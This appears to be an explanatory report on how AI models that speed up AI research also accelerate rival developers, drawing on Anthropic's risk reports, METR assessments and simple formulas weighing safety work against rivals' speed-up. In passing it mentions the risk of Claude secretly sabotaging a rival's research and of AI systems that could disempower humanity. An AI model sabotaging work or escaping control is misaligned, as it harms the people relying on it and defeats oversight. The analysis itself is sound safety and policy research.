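# How AI models that speed up AI research also help competing and less cautious developers

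## What is the argument about research spillover?

Frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train AI models that are among the most capable of their day, and they already use their own models to help build better ones. A research-accelerating model makes AI research and engineering measurably faster for whoever uses it, and research spillover is the part of that speed-up that reaches developers other than the model's builder. The subject comes up mainly in AI safety. A developer may build such a model hoping to speed up alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and then sell the same model to customers who include its competitors. If those competitors are less careful, the developer may end up with faster safety research but less time to do it in.

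### How developers offer frontier models

Most people use frontier models through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code also rely on a remote model, but it works as an agent that reads and edits a customer's files, runs the program and tries again when something fails. Developers of such closed models keep significant control over how people use them, as the Center for AI Safety notes in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), and can patch jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's restrictions) as they come to light. They lose nearly all of that control if they release open weights (the model's trained parameters), because anyone with the hardware can then run the model and alter it, including its safeguards.

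A developer can also limit a model to internal deployment, using it only inside the company, often as a first stage before public release. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at frontier companies often start working with a new model before the public gets it. The report is based on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with company staff, officials and academics. A forum post, *Model access for third parties*, lists reasons why outsiders may have worse models than insiders. The developer may never release its best model, may release it late, or may release a version that refuses some requests. These limits also hold back any rival that depends on buying access.

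A developer can release the same model in different forms to different users. The system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Anthropic's June 2026 release describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of the same weights. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend critical software infrastructure, and put Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, on general sale. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives Fable 5's API price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

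### What the models do for researchers

Toner and colleagues divide AI research between research scientists, who propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results, and research engineers, who write code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. At the time of the workshop, models helped most with the engineering. One machine learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that train models by trial and error. Developers also use models in bulk to filter training data or to grade answers that a person would once have had to read.

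Models have taken on more since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Claude also often diagnoses faults. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude isolated the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Models are also improving at what the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, calls research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth trying, though the evidence for this is less clear than for engineering.

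Anthropic's most telling example is a safety project in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open alignment problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measures how much of the gap they recovered between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so this is some way from automated alignment research. But the agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again. Developers go through much the same loop to make a model more capable, so anyone who rents the model can use it for safety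 or capabilities research.

### The argument, step by step

The worry about spillover follows from that overlap. Each step below can fail on its own, and a different question tests it.

1. A frontier model speeds up AI research for whoever uses it. See "How much does access to a strong model speed up a rival's research?"
2. A careful developer spends part of the speed-up on alignment, so its alignment throughput (the useful safety research it completes per month) goes up. See "When does a rival's speed-up cancel a gain in safety research?"
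3. Rivals get much of the same help. They buy access, or train their own models on the outputs of the stronger one, which is distillation. They run open weights, pick up ideas, and benefit from the investment that a successful model attracts. See "What can a competitor copy through distillation, and how well is it prevented?" and "What spreads through open weights, published ideas and investment?"
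4. Some of those rivals are less careful. See "Are the developers who gain less cautious, and does safety research reach them too?"
5. So dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, in less careful hands, and this offsets some or all of the safety gain. How much it offsets is again a matter for "When does a rival's speed-up cancel a gain in safety research?"

The argument also assumes that the developer cannot sell the model while keeping the research help to itself. "Can a developer sell a model and forbid its use for building rivals?" and "Does limiting who gets the strongest models contain the effect?" test that assumption.

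The amount of alignment research a developer finishes before dangerous systems arrive equals its monthly output times the number of months it has. If a research-accelerating model doubles that output but spillover halves the months, the total stays the same. A small spillover reduces the model's benefit, while a large one could leave the world worse off than if the developer had never released it.

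The argument applies even if the AI model itself is safe and most rivals are careful, though critics sometimes attack it on these points. A well-behaved Claude could still help a careless company train a different model, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows why a single careless laboratory might be enough. In this economic model of competing laboratories, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stake of every laboratory, while the commercial prize depends on who arrives when. Each laboratory therefore bears only part of the danger it creates and has a private reason to hurry. Safety audits can lower the risk in this setting, but they do not change the reward for speed.

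Behind the argument stands an older idea, differential technological development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), argued that nobody can reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because some country or company will always slip past a ban. What people can influence is how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, above all those that protect against other technologies, so that vaccines, for example, come before new biological weapons. Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, later turned this into a principle for governments, and added low-risk substitutes to the list of things to bring forward. Bostrom's treatment of the mixed case is the part that bears most on spillover.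 Developments that advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security, in Bostrom's view, unless a responsible country makes them, and then they help to the extent that they widen its superiority over potential enemies. Put a careful developer in the country's place and a model that speeds up all AI research is just such a development. It does good by extending the developer's lead, the time by which its capabilities are ahead of others', and spillover shortens that lead. (The principle does not by itself recommend slowing AI down. In 2002 Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers.)

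### Anthropic's own statement

The frankest account of the problem by a frontier developer is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in February as the first in a series under its safety policy. Most of the report assesses what Claude might do, or might help someone do. Section 6.1, "Acceleration dynamics", concerns what Anthropic does to the rest of the industry. By developing powerful models, the company writes, it may enable other developers to do so faster, through three channels:

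- **Distillation.** Other developers may train on Claude's outputs. This violates Anthropic's terms of service, and the company works to prevent it.
- **Leaks and inference.** Others may obtain Anthropic's intellectual property, or study its models and work out how to reach the same capabilities.
- **General acceleration.** Anthropic's sales show that AI is commercially viable, which draws in investment, and its reservations of computing power lead to a greater supply of it.

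Anthropic makes nearly the same argument about itself. It says that even if it keeps the direct risks of its own models low, it may be speeding up other developers whose systems pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

Anthropic does not claim to know whether acceleration is bad on balance, and a footnote gives considerations on both sides. Faster progress could increase risk because it leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous. It also leaves fewer rounds in which to improve safeguards before capabilities become very strong, and gives the wider world less chance to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it.

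On the other hand, faster AI research may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian regimes. It may also make highly advanced AI more likely to come from methods similar to today's, which Anthropic thinks tend to avoid the kind of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. And that AI may arrive while hardware is still fairly scarce. Anthropic fears that abundant hardware could speed up progress even more and lead AI to create greater imbalances of power.

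Spillover weakens some of these reasons more than others. The points about training methods and hardware depend on when powerful AI is built, so they hold whichever developer builds it first. The point about democracies depends on which developers speed up. If a developer under an authoritarian government can distil Claude, Anthropic's progress also speeds up that developer and preserves much less of the democracies' lead. The footnote treats acceleration as one quantity, but assessing spillover requires considering it separately for each developer.

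Anthropic treats research spillover as a caveat to its conclusion that risks are low. It says the factors involved are "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze" but meaningfully qualify that conclusion, and it mentions them again in its overall assessment.

The list of channels leaves out the most direct one, in which a rival's engineers use Claude to write their training code. Anthropic may have meant to cover it with the "etc." that ends the third channel, but the examples there are about money and computing. The omission is odd because Anthropic knew that rivals were among its users. In a chapter of the same report about the risk that Claude might secretly sabotage a rival's research, Anthropic expected major technology companies to use Claude Opus 4.6, "including, in some cases, other frontier AI developers". Anthropic addressed direct use four months later, when it cited section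 6.1 in its June 2026 system card as the motive for new classifiers in Fable 5 that detect work on frontier model development.

Other developers and lawmakers had also singled out AI that speeds up AI research, but they focused on different risks. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development, and a California law requires each large frontier developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. The security guards against theft, and the California provision covers developers' own use of their models, so neither does much to stop a competitor from using a paid account to speed up its research.

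### The case for selling anyway

The strongest reply is that a careful developer has to earn money and stay near the frontier to influence anyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, presents this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an outside analysis by an AI governance research organisation, identifies this reasoning as Anthropic's main justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026. The earlier version had committed the company to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

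The reply also has a more hopeful half. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety. Anthropic adds that working on widely used frontier models gives it credibility with policymakers that it would otherwise lack, and lets it develop safety practices that other companies might adopt. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) defends wide release on separate grounds, arguing that it gives outside safety researchers better tools and better models to study, and keeps the strongest capabilities from being held by only a few.

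This reply accepts that rivals speed up, but holds that the benefit of the careful developer's presence outweighs the harm from the speed-up. That could well be true, but the companies that make this case also profit from it, and it depends on a lead that spillover reduces. Amodei no longer thinks that investing in risk prevention is sufficient, and wrote in September 2026 that developers must also slow the pace at which they improve capabilities. The need for revenue is a reason to sell models, but hardly a reason to sell every use of them to every buyer. A bank's subscription pays for safety research just as well as a rival laboratory's does, and gives the rival far less help.

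## How much does access to a strong model speed up a rival's research?

A model's speed-up factor is how many months of unaided research a team completes in one month with the model's help. At a factor of 2, a year's research takes six months. The best estimates for a frontier developer using its own models are now close to 2. A rival that buys access probably gains less, mainly because it gets the model later and already has models of its own.

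### What models can do on their own

METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models on tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and measures each task's length by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

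Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but from a lower level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a model on tasks that a program can score, such as making code run faster. Training a model to choose a research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

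Anthropic sees a similar split in its own tests. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour during an open-ended investigation. Claude proposed a next step based on the work up to that point, and another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It preferred Mythos Preview's proposals 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. These figures show Claude's judgement improving, but they don't show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic deliberately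 picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement.

None of this converts directly into a speed-up factor. An engineer whose model completes a 27-hour task in half its attempts still has to describe the task and check whether the attempt succeeded.

### How much faster Anthropic now works

The most detailed figures for a frontier developer are about Anthropic, which changed its account of them considerably during 2026. In its February risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of its staff. METR reviewed this argument and thought the survey was weak evidence because Anthropic had asked too few people, offered coarse answer options, framed the questions poorly and counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research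 substantially before fully automating it, which is what matters for spillover. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain at that time was somewhat lower. It estimated a much smaller effect on its overall pace of progress. The April system card for Mythos Preview described that acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and said that most of it was in engineering.

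*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

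To meet that threshold, progress must be running, or about to run, at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI, rather than extra computing power, must be a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already met it.

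METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on interviews with about fifteen Anthropic employees and on internal data about benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

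The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look bigger than it was.

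METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. If the company now works at twice its old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

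That is the best single figure for a frontier developer, but outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR did not get to try the unreleased models itself. "No sustained doubling" was a fair description in April but was probably out of date, or nearly so, by November, when the main doubt was how long the faster pace would last.

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, but this figure is not the speed-up of the rest of the industry. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop, neither of which concerns how much AI helps rivals: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

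### Why coding output overstates research progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company's models were improving about twice as fast. Some of that difference comes from people misjudging their own speed, and the rest comes from the work needed to get from written code to a better model.

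In early 2025, METR ran the best-known test of whether people can judge how much AI speeds them up. It recruited experienced open-source programmers and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. That slowdown is out of date, since the trial used models from before the rise of capable agents. METR tried to repeat the trial, paying $50 an hour instead of $150. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the new study was missing the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most, and probably the keenest AI users as well. METR therefore treats its newer estimate as a likely lower bound. Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on people's own judgement of how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and gains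 in the value of the work, and warned that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

Records of what programmers produce are more reliable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Ten months after the order, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per person had nearly doubled, and colleagues later reverted no larger a share of the changes than before. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review came to cover more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

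*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in a larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both AI-written and human-written code. By the end of the period, at least 17% of the pull requests showed traces of AI. A research team that stops reading its code may run more experiments but trust the results less.

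*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the gains shrink on the way to a finished product. Demirer and his colleagues combined the work records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with data on their use of AI. They then compared developers who adopted each kind of tool with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, developers started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

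In some ways, it is easier to turn a strong model's help into progress in AI research than in app-making. A laboratory can learn from an experiment without customers installing anything, and a better training method is useful even if only one company uses it. But someone still has to decide what to try, wait for the training run and work out what the result means.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula captures the effect of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Take a project that lasts one month without AI. A model helps with a share *p* of the work and makes that share go *k* times as fast. The part it helps with now takes *p*/*k* of a month. The rest still takes 1 − *p*, so the whole project lasts (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*, and

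speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If the model helps with half the work and makes that half four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of a month, a speed-up of 1.6. Making the model better at the same half soon stops helping much. The speed-up is 1.8 at *k* = 10, and would be only 2 even if that half took no time at all. Extending the model's help to 80% of the work, with *k* still at 4, gives a speed-up of 2.5. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law. The figures from Demirer and colleagues fit it if coding is a bit over a third of the work of getting out a release, since speeding up 36% of the work by a factor of 2.8 gives an overall speed-up of 1.3.

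Anthropic's caution in the spring makes sense under the bottleneck formula. The company estimated that to double its overall progress, it would need about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or roughly 40-fold instead of fourfold. The formula gives the same result if the model helps with about 51% of the work. At that share, a fourfold gain speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.6. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the estimate, arguing that making staff 40 times faster would much more than double progress.

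The disagreement is over how rigid the bottleneck is. The formula assumes that a researcher can't make up for slow thinking or scarce experiments by writing more code, but in practice people can to some extent, for example by building a tool that gets more out of each experiment. Economists measure this flexibility with an elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when neither kind of work can replace the other and rises as they become interchangeable. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, applied this idea to the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reported. Kwa's general formula reduces to the bottleneck formula when the elasticity is 0. In that case, if researchers spend half their time coding, code output could at most double, well short of eightfold, because the other half of the work would limit the pace.

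If the new code is worth as much per line as the old, researchers must be substituting some coding for other work. At an elasticity of substitution of 1, a researcher's output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.8 times. This gain hardly changes for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. If coding can't replace much other work, an eightfold rise in code implies that AI makes coding enormously faster and leaves researchers a lot of time for other things. If coding can replace more of that work, the same rise implies a smaller speed-up in coding, with researchers spending most of their day on it.

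The weak point is the value of the code. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early trial it seems to have written about 1.8 times as many, though the sample was tiny. Researchers also now build things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of a project's dependencies and a complete redo of a statistical method for one sanity check. Adjusting for that many extra lines, and for AI helping less with high-stakes code, lowers the researcher's gain to about 2. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5.

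Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI and human effort in making software, which is a reason to use a lower value. But at 0.3, Kwa's formula implies that AI makes Anthropic's coding over 100 times faster and that its researchers spend under 4% of their time coding, which is hard to believe. Either AI research is less bottlenecked than ordinary software development, or a good part of the eightfold rise is code of little value, and probably both are true to some degree.

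A faster researcher also needs computing power to run experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which research progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. By this rule, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research overall about 1.8 times as fast. METR's assessment four months later implies much the same figure. The agreement is partly luck, because the two estimates use different baseline years, but they come from quite different data.

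### Do leaders or followers gain more?

All these measurements come from a company using its own models or from programmers in general. Anthropic expected other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6, but none of these studies measured an AI laboratory before and after it bought a competitor's coding agent. Nor did they measure the effect on open-source projects that train models. With so little direct evidence, any estimate of a rival's gain has to start from the gain of the company that built the model and adjust it.

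Under Greenblatt's rule, the same improvement in labour speeds up research by the same factor in a laboratory with a lot of computing power and in one with little, even though computing power is the most obvious difference to adjust for. If staff become four times as productive, research in each laboratory goes 2.1 times as fast. The leader still gains more research in absolute terms, because it was doing more to begin with.

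Under the bottleneck formula, a follower with few chips gains less from AI than a leader with plenty. Suppose the leader spends 30% of project time waiting for training runs and doing other things AI can't help with, while the follower, which has to queue for chips, spends 70%. If AI makes everything else four times as fast, the leader's research becomes 2.1 times as fast and the follower's only 1.3 times. These percentages are made up, but the follower gains less whenever chips are what it is short of. A follower that can't afford very large training runs also can't use improvements that only show up in them.

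Anthropic's experience suggests that the leading developer, at least, is still some way from being limited by compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that the company reached a roughly twofold speed-up without running into a compute bottleneck. This is evidence against the strictest bottleneck views, though Davidson thinks compute could still become a limit later. Anthropic's experience is much weaker evidence about a laboratory with a tenth of the chips.

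Followers have some advantages too. Catching up is easier to specify than discovery because someone has already shown that the target can be reached, and models help most with well-specified work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. When a follower buys access, the agents also run on the seller's hardware, so the follower can keep its own chips for experiments. The Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision cost about $22 per hour of agent time, which a small laboratory could easily afford.

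Frontier companies can run far more agents than that. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that they use about 10,000 times as much computing on their own AIs as members of the public do. A well-funded rival falls somewhere in between.

The builder also gets the model first. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, but ordinary customers couldn't buy Fable 5 until June. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a three-month delay leaves outsiders with models that can handle tasks a little over half as long as the builder's models can. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump at Mythos.

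Anthropic's code figures allow a rough estimate of how much the delay matters. The table applies the square root from Kwa's simplest model, and then Greenblatt's exponent, to data from three quarters. It doesn't adjust for wordy or low-value code, so all the speed-ups are on the high side.

| Quarter | Code merged per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Researcher speed-up | Overall research speed-up |
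|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

A rival that works just as Anthropic does, but one quarter later, gets 1.6 when Anthropic gets 1.8, which is a fairly small handicap. A delay of two quarters cuts the rival to 1.3, mostly because the models improved so quickly that winter. The same delay would matter less in a slower year.

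Those gains are relative to having no AI at all, but every serious rival already has some. Spillover adds the difference between the model a rival can buy and the best one it already has. A developer whose own models are as good as Anthropic's public ones gains almost nothing by buying Claude. One whose models resemble those of late 2025 could raise its speedup from 1.3 to 1.6 by buying those of early 2026, and so work about a quarter faster. The poorest followers have the most to gain from a better model but lack the chips to make full use of it. So the developer that benefits most from buying access is probably one with plenty of computing power and second-rate models.

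More chips can speed up such a developer's research as much as better agents can. Under Greenblatt's rule, tripling its computing power speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6, the same as the whole gain in the table's middle row. Kwa estimates that compute is currently growing roughly threefold per year.

A buyer also has to learn to use the agents. A study by He and colleagues found that developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, but doubled after roughly nine months of use (or reached 1.5 times, under stricter statistical controls). A rival laboratory would start well beyond that 12% gain, because its engineers already work with agents every day and much of their skill should carry over from one model to the next. But some of the know-how stays with the company that built the model. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information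 "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, part of Anthropic's speed-up comes from methods that a rival doesn't get with a paid account.

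## When does a rival's speed-up cancel a gain in safety research?

A small calculation shows that spillover to rivals can easily cancel a gain in safety research. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on what kind of safety work the developer does and who reaches the danger first.

### The offset formula

Suppose a less careful rival would reach some dangerous capability in *T* months without help from AI. A careful developer builds a research-accelerating model that multiplies its alignment throughput by *s*. The rival gets some of the same help, and its research goes *r* times as fast. It now arrives after *T*/*r* months, and by then the careful developer has done

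safety work = *sT*/*r*,

counted in months of unaided work. With no AI model at all, it would have done *T*. So the gain vanishes when *r* = *s*, however long *T* is. The table takes *T* = 24 and *s* = 2.

| Rival's speed-up (*r*) | Months until the rival arrives | Safety work done, in unaided months |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model at all | 24 | 24 |
| 1 (no spillover) | 24 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 32 |
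| 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 |

The same small increase in spillover eliminates more safety work when *r* is low. Raising *r* from 1 to 1.1 eliminates the equivalent of more than four months of unaided safety work, while raising it from 2 to 2.1 eliminates about one.

The rough estimates in the previous section are a research speed-up of 1.8 for Anthropic and 1.6 for a similar rival one quarter behind. If safety research speeds up as much as the rest, the careful developer does 1.8 × 24 / 1.6 = 27 months of safety work, only three more than if neither developer had AI help. If only the rival had no AI help, the careful developer would do 43 months of safety work.

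The formula also assumes that the safety work still helps if a different company builds the dangerous system, which depends on whether rivals adopt the findings.

### What if the rival could buy the help elsewhere?

Serious rivals have their own AI models and can buy from other developers, so assuming they would otherwise have no AI help exaggerates how much a single sale speeds them up.

Suppose the rival could reach *r* = 1.4 with a similar model from another supplier and 1.6 with the careful developer's model. With *T* = 24 and *s* = 2 as before, the sale moves the rival's arrival from about 17.1 months to 15, and the safety work done falls from about 34 unaided months to 30. The sale accounts for about four months of the total drop from 48, and the other 14 would have been lost without it.

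This is a good reply to the charge that selling a strong model undoes its benefit for safety. It also implies that, to break even, the developer has to use the revenue to raise its alignment throughput by a factor of 1.6/1.4, or about 14%. Income from the general public could plausibly pay for that, but one rival's subscriptions probably couldn't.

But every supplier can make the same reply. Suppose three companies sell equally good models, and a rival without access to any of them would be stuck at *r* = 1.2. Each company can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing, since the rival would buy from one of the other two. Together they raise the rival's *r* from 1.2 to 1.6, which brings its arrival forward from 20 months to 15 and cuts the safety work from 40 months to 30. If each company counts only the effect of its own sale, none of them is responsible for the loss.

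Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. They acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone. The argument that a rival could get the same help elsewhere is weaker for the company with the best model, because no one else can offer equivalent help.

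### Does safety research speed up as much as capabilities research?

The same AI model drives both *s* and *r*, but it may not help both kinds of research equally. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help people build more capable ones. In the other, people use trustworthy AI systems to make the next ones safer, judge risks better and hold development back when necessary. Carlsmith thinks disaster is likely if AI labour can't help safety work to a degree comparable with its help to capabilities work, at least if alignment is fairly hard and developers don't show a lot of restraint.

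Safety work may well speed up less, because AI models are best at tasks that a program can score, and nobody has a good way to score whether an AI system's goals are safe. If *s* is only 1.5 while *r* is 1.6, the careful developer completes 22.5 months of safety work, slightly less than the 24 it would have completed if nobody had the AI model.

In the forum post *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher says AI agents became far more useful over the previous six months. The researcher thinks the speed-up depends mostly on how conceptual the work is, with more conceptual work gaining less. They consider their own work more conceptual than most safety research, so they expect other safety researchers to gain more on average. This is one person's impression, and people have misjudged their own speed-ups before.

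Safety research may also depend less on computing power. If labour's exponent in Greenblatt's rule were 0.8 (a guess) instead of 0.55, researchers who became 2.8 times as productive would speed up safety research by a factor of 2.3 rather than 1.8. With *r* at 1.6, they would do about 34 months of safety work. The measurements in the previous section covered coding and progress in capabilities, so *s* is less certain than *r*, and the plausible values lie on both sides of break-even.

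Some safety work hardly speeds up at all. A study that follows people for 18 months to see how an AI companion affects them takes 18 months, however many agents help to analyse the results. With *T* = 24, the researchers could finish it before the rival arrives if *r* is 1.3, but not if *r* is 1.6. Legislatures and safety regulators also follow schedules that AI does little to shorten. For work like this *s* is close to 1, so any spillover is a loss. If the rival and other safety research both sped up by a factor of 2, the time available for this slower work would still halve.

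### Which months matter most

The formula gives every month equal weight, but some safety work needs a strong model to study. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long-running tasks, and they saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. It could hardly have done this work a year earlier, because it had no such model then.

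Faster capabilities research uses up time for safety, but it also lets this kind of work start sooner. The length of time between the developer getting a model worth studying and someone building one that nobody can control then matters most. Carlsmith calls this period a "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. If developers can slow down only for a limited time, Carlsmith would have them do it during this period, because AI labour makes each month more useful.

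The careful developer can lose more safety work when the rival speeds up during the sweet spot than when it speeds up earlier, even if the rival saves less time. In a variation on the example, the rival spends 18 of its 24 months with fairly weak AI models, when *s* is 1.2, and 6 in the sweet spot, when *s* is 4. Without spillover, the careful developer does 21.6 + 24 = 45.6 months of safety work. If the rival goes twice as fast only during the first 18 months, it saves nine months and the developer loses 10.8 months of safety work. If it goes twice as fast only during the sweet spot, it saves three months and the developer loses 12 months of safety work.

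Progress may also be fastest when time is most valuable. In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, and the paper assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months.

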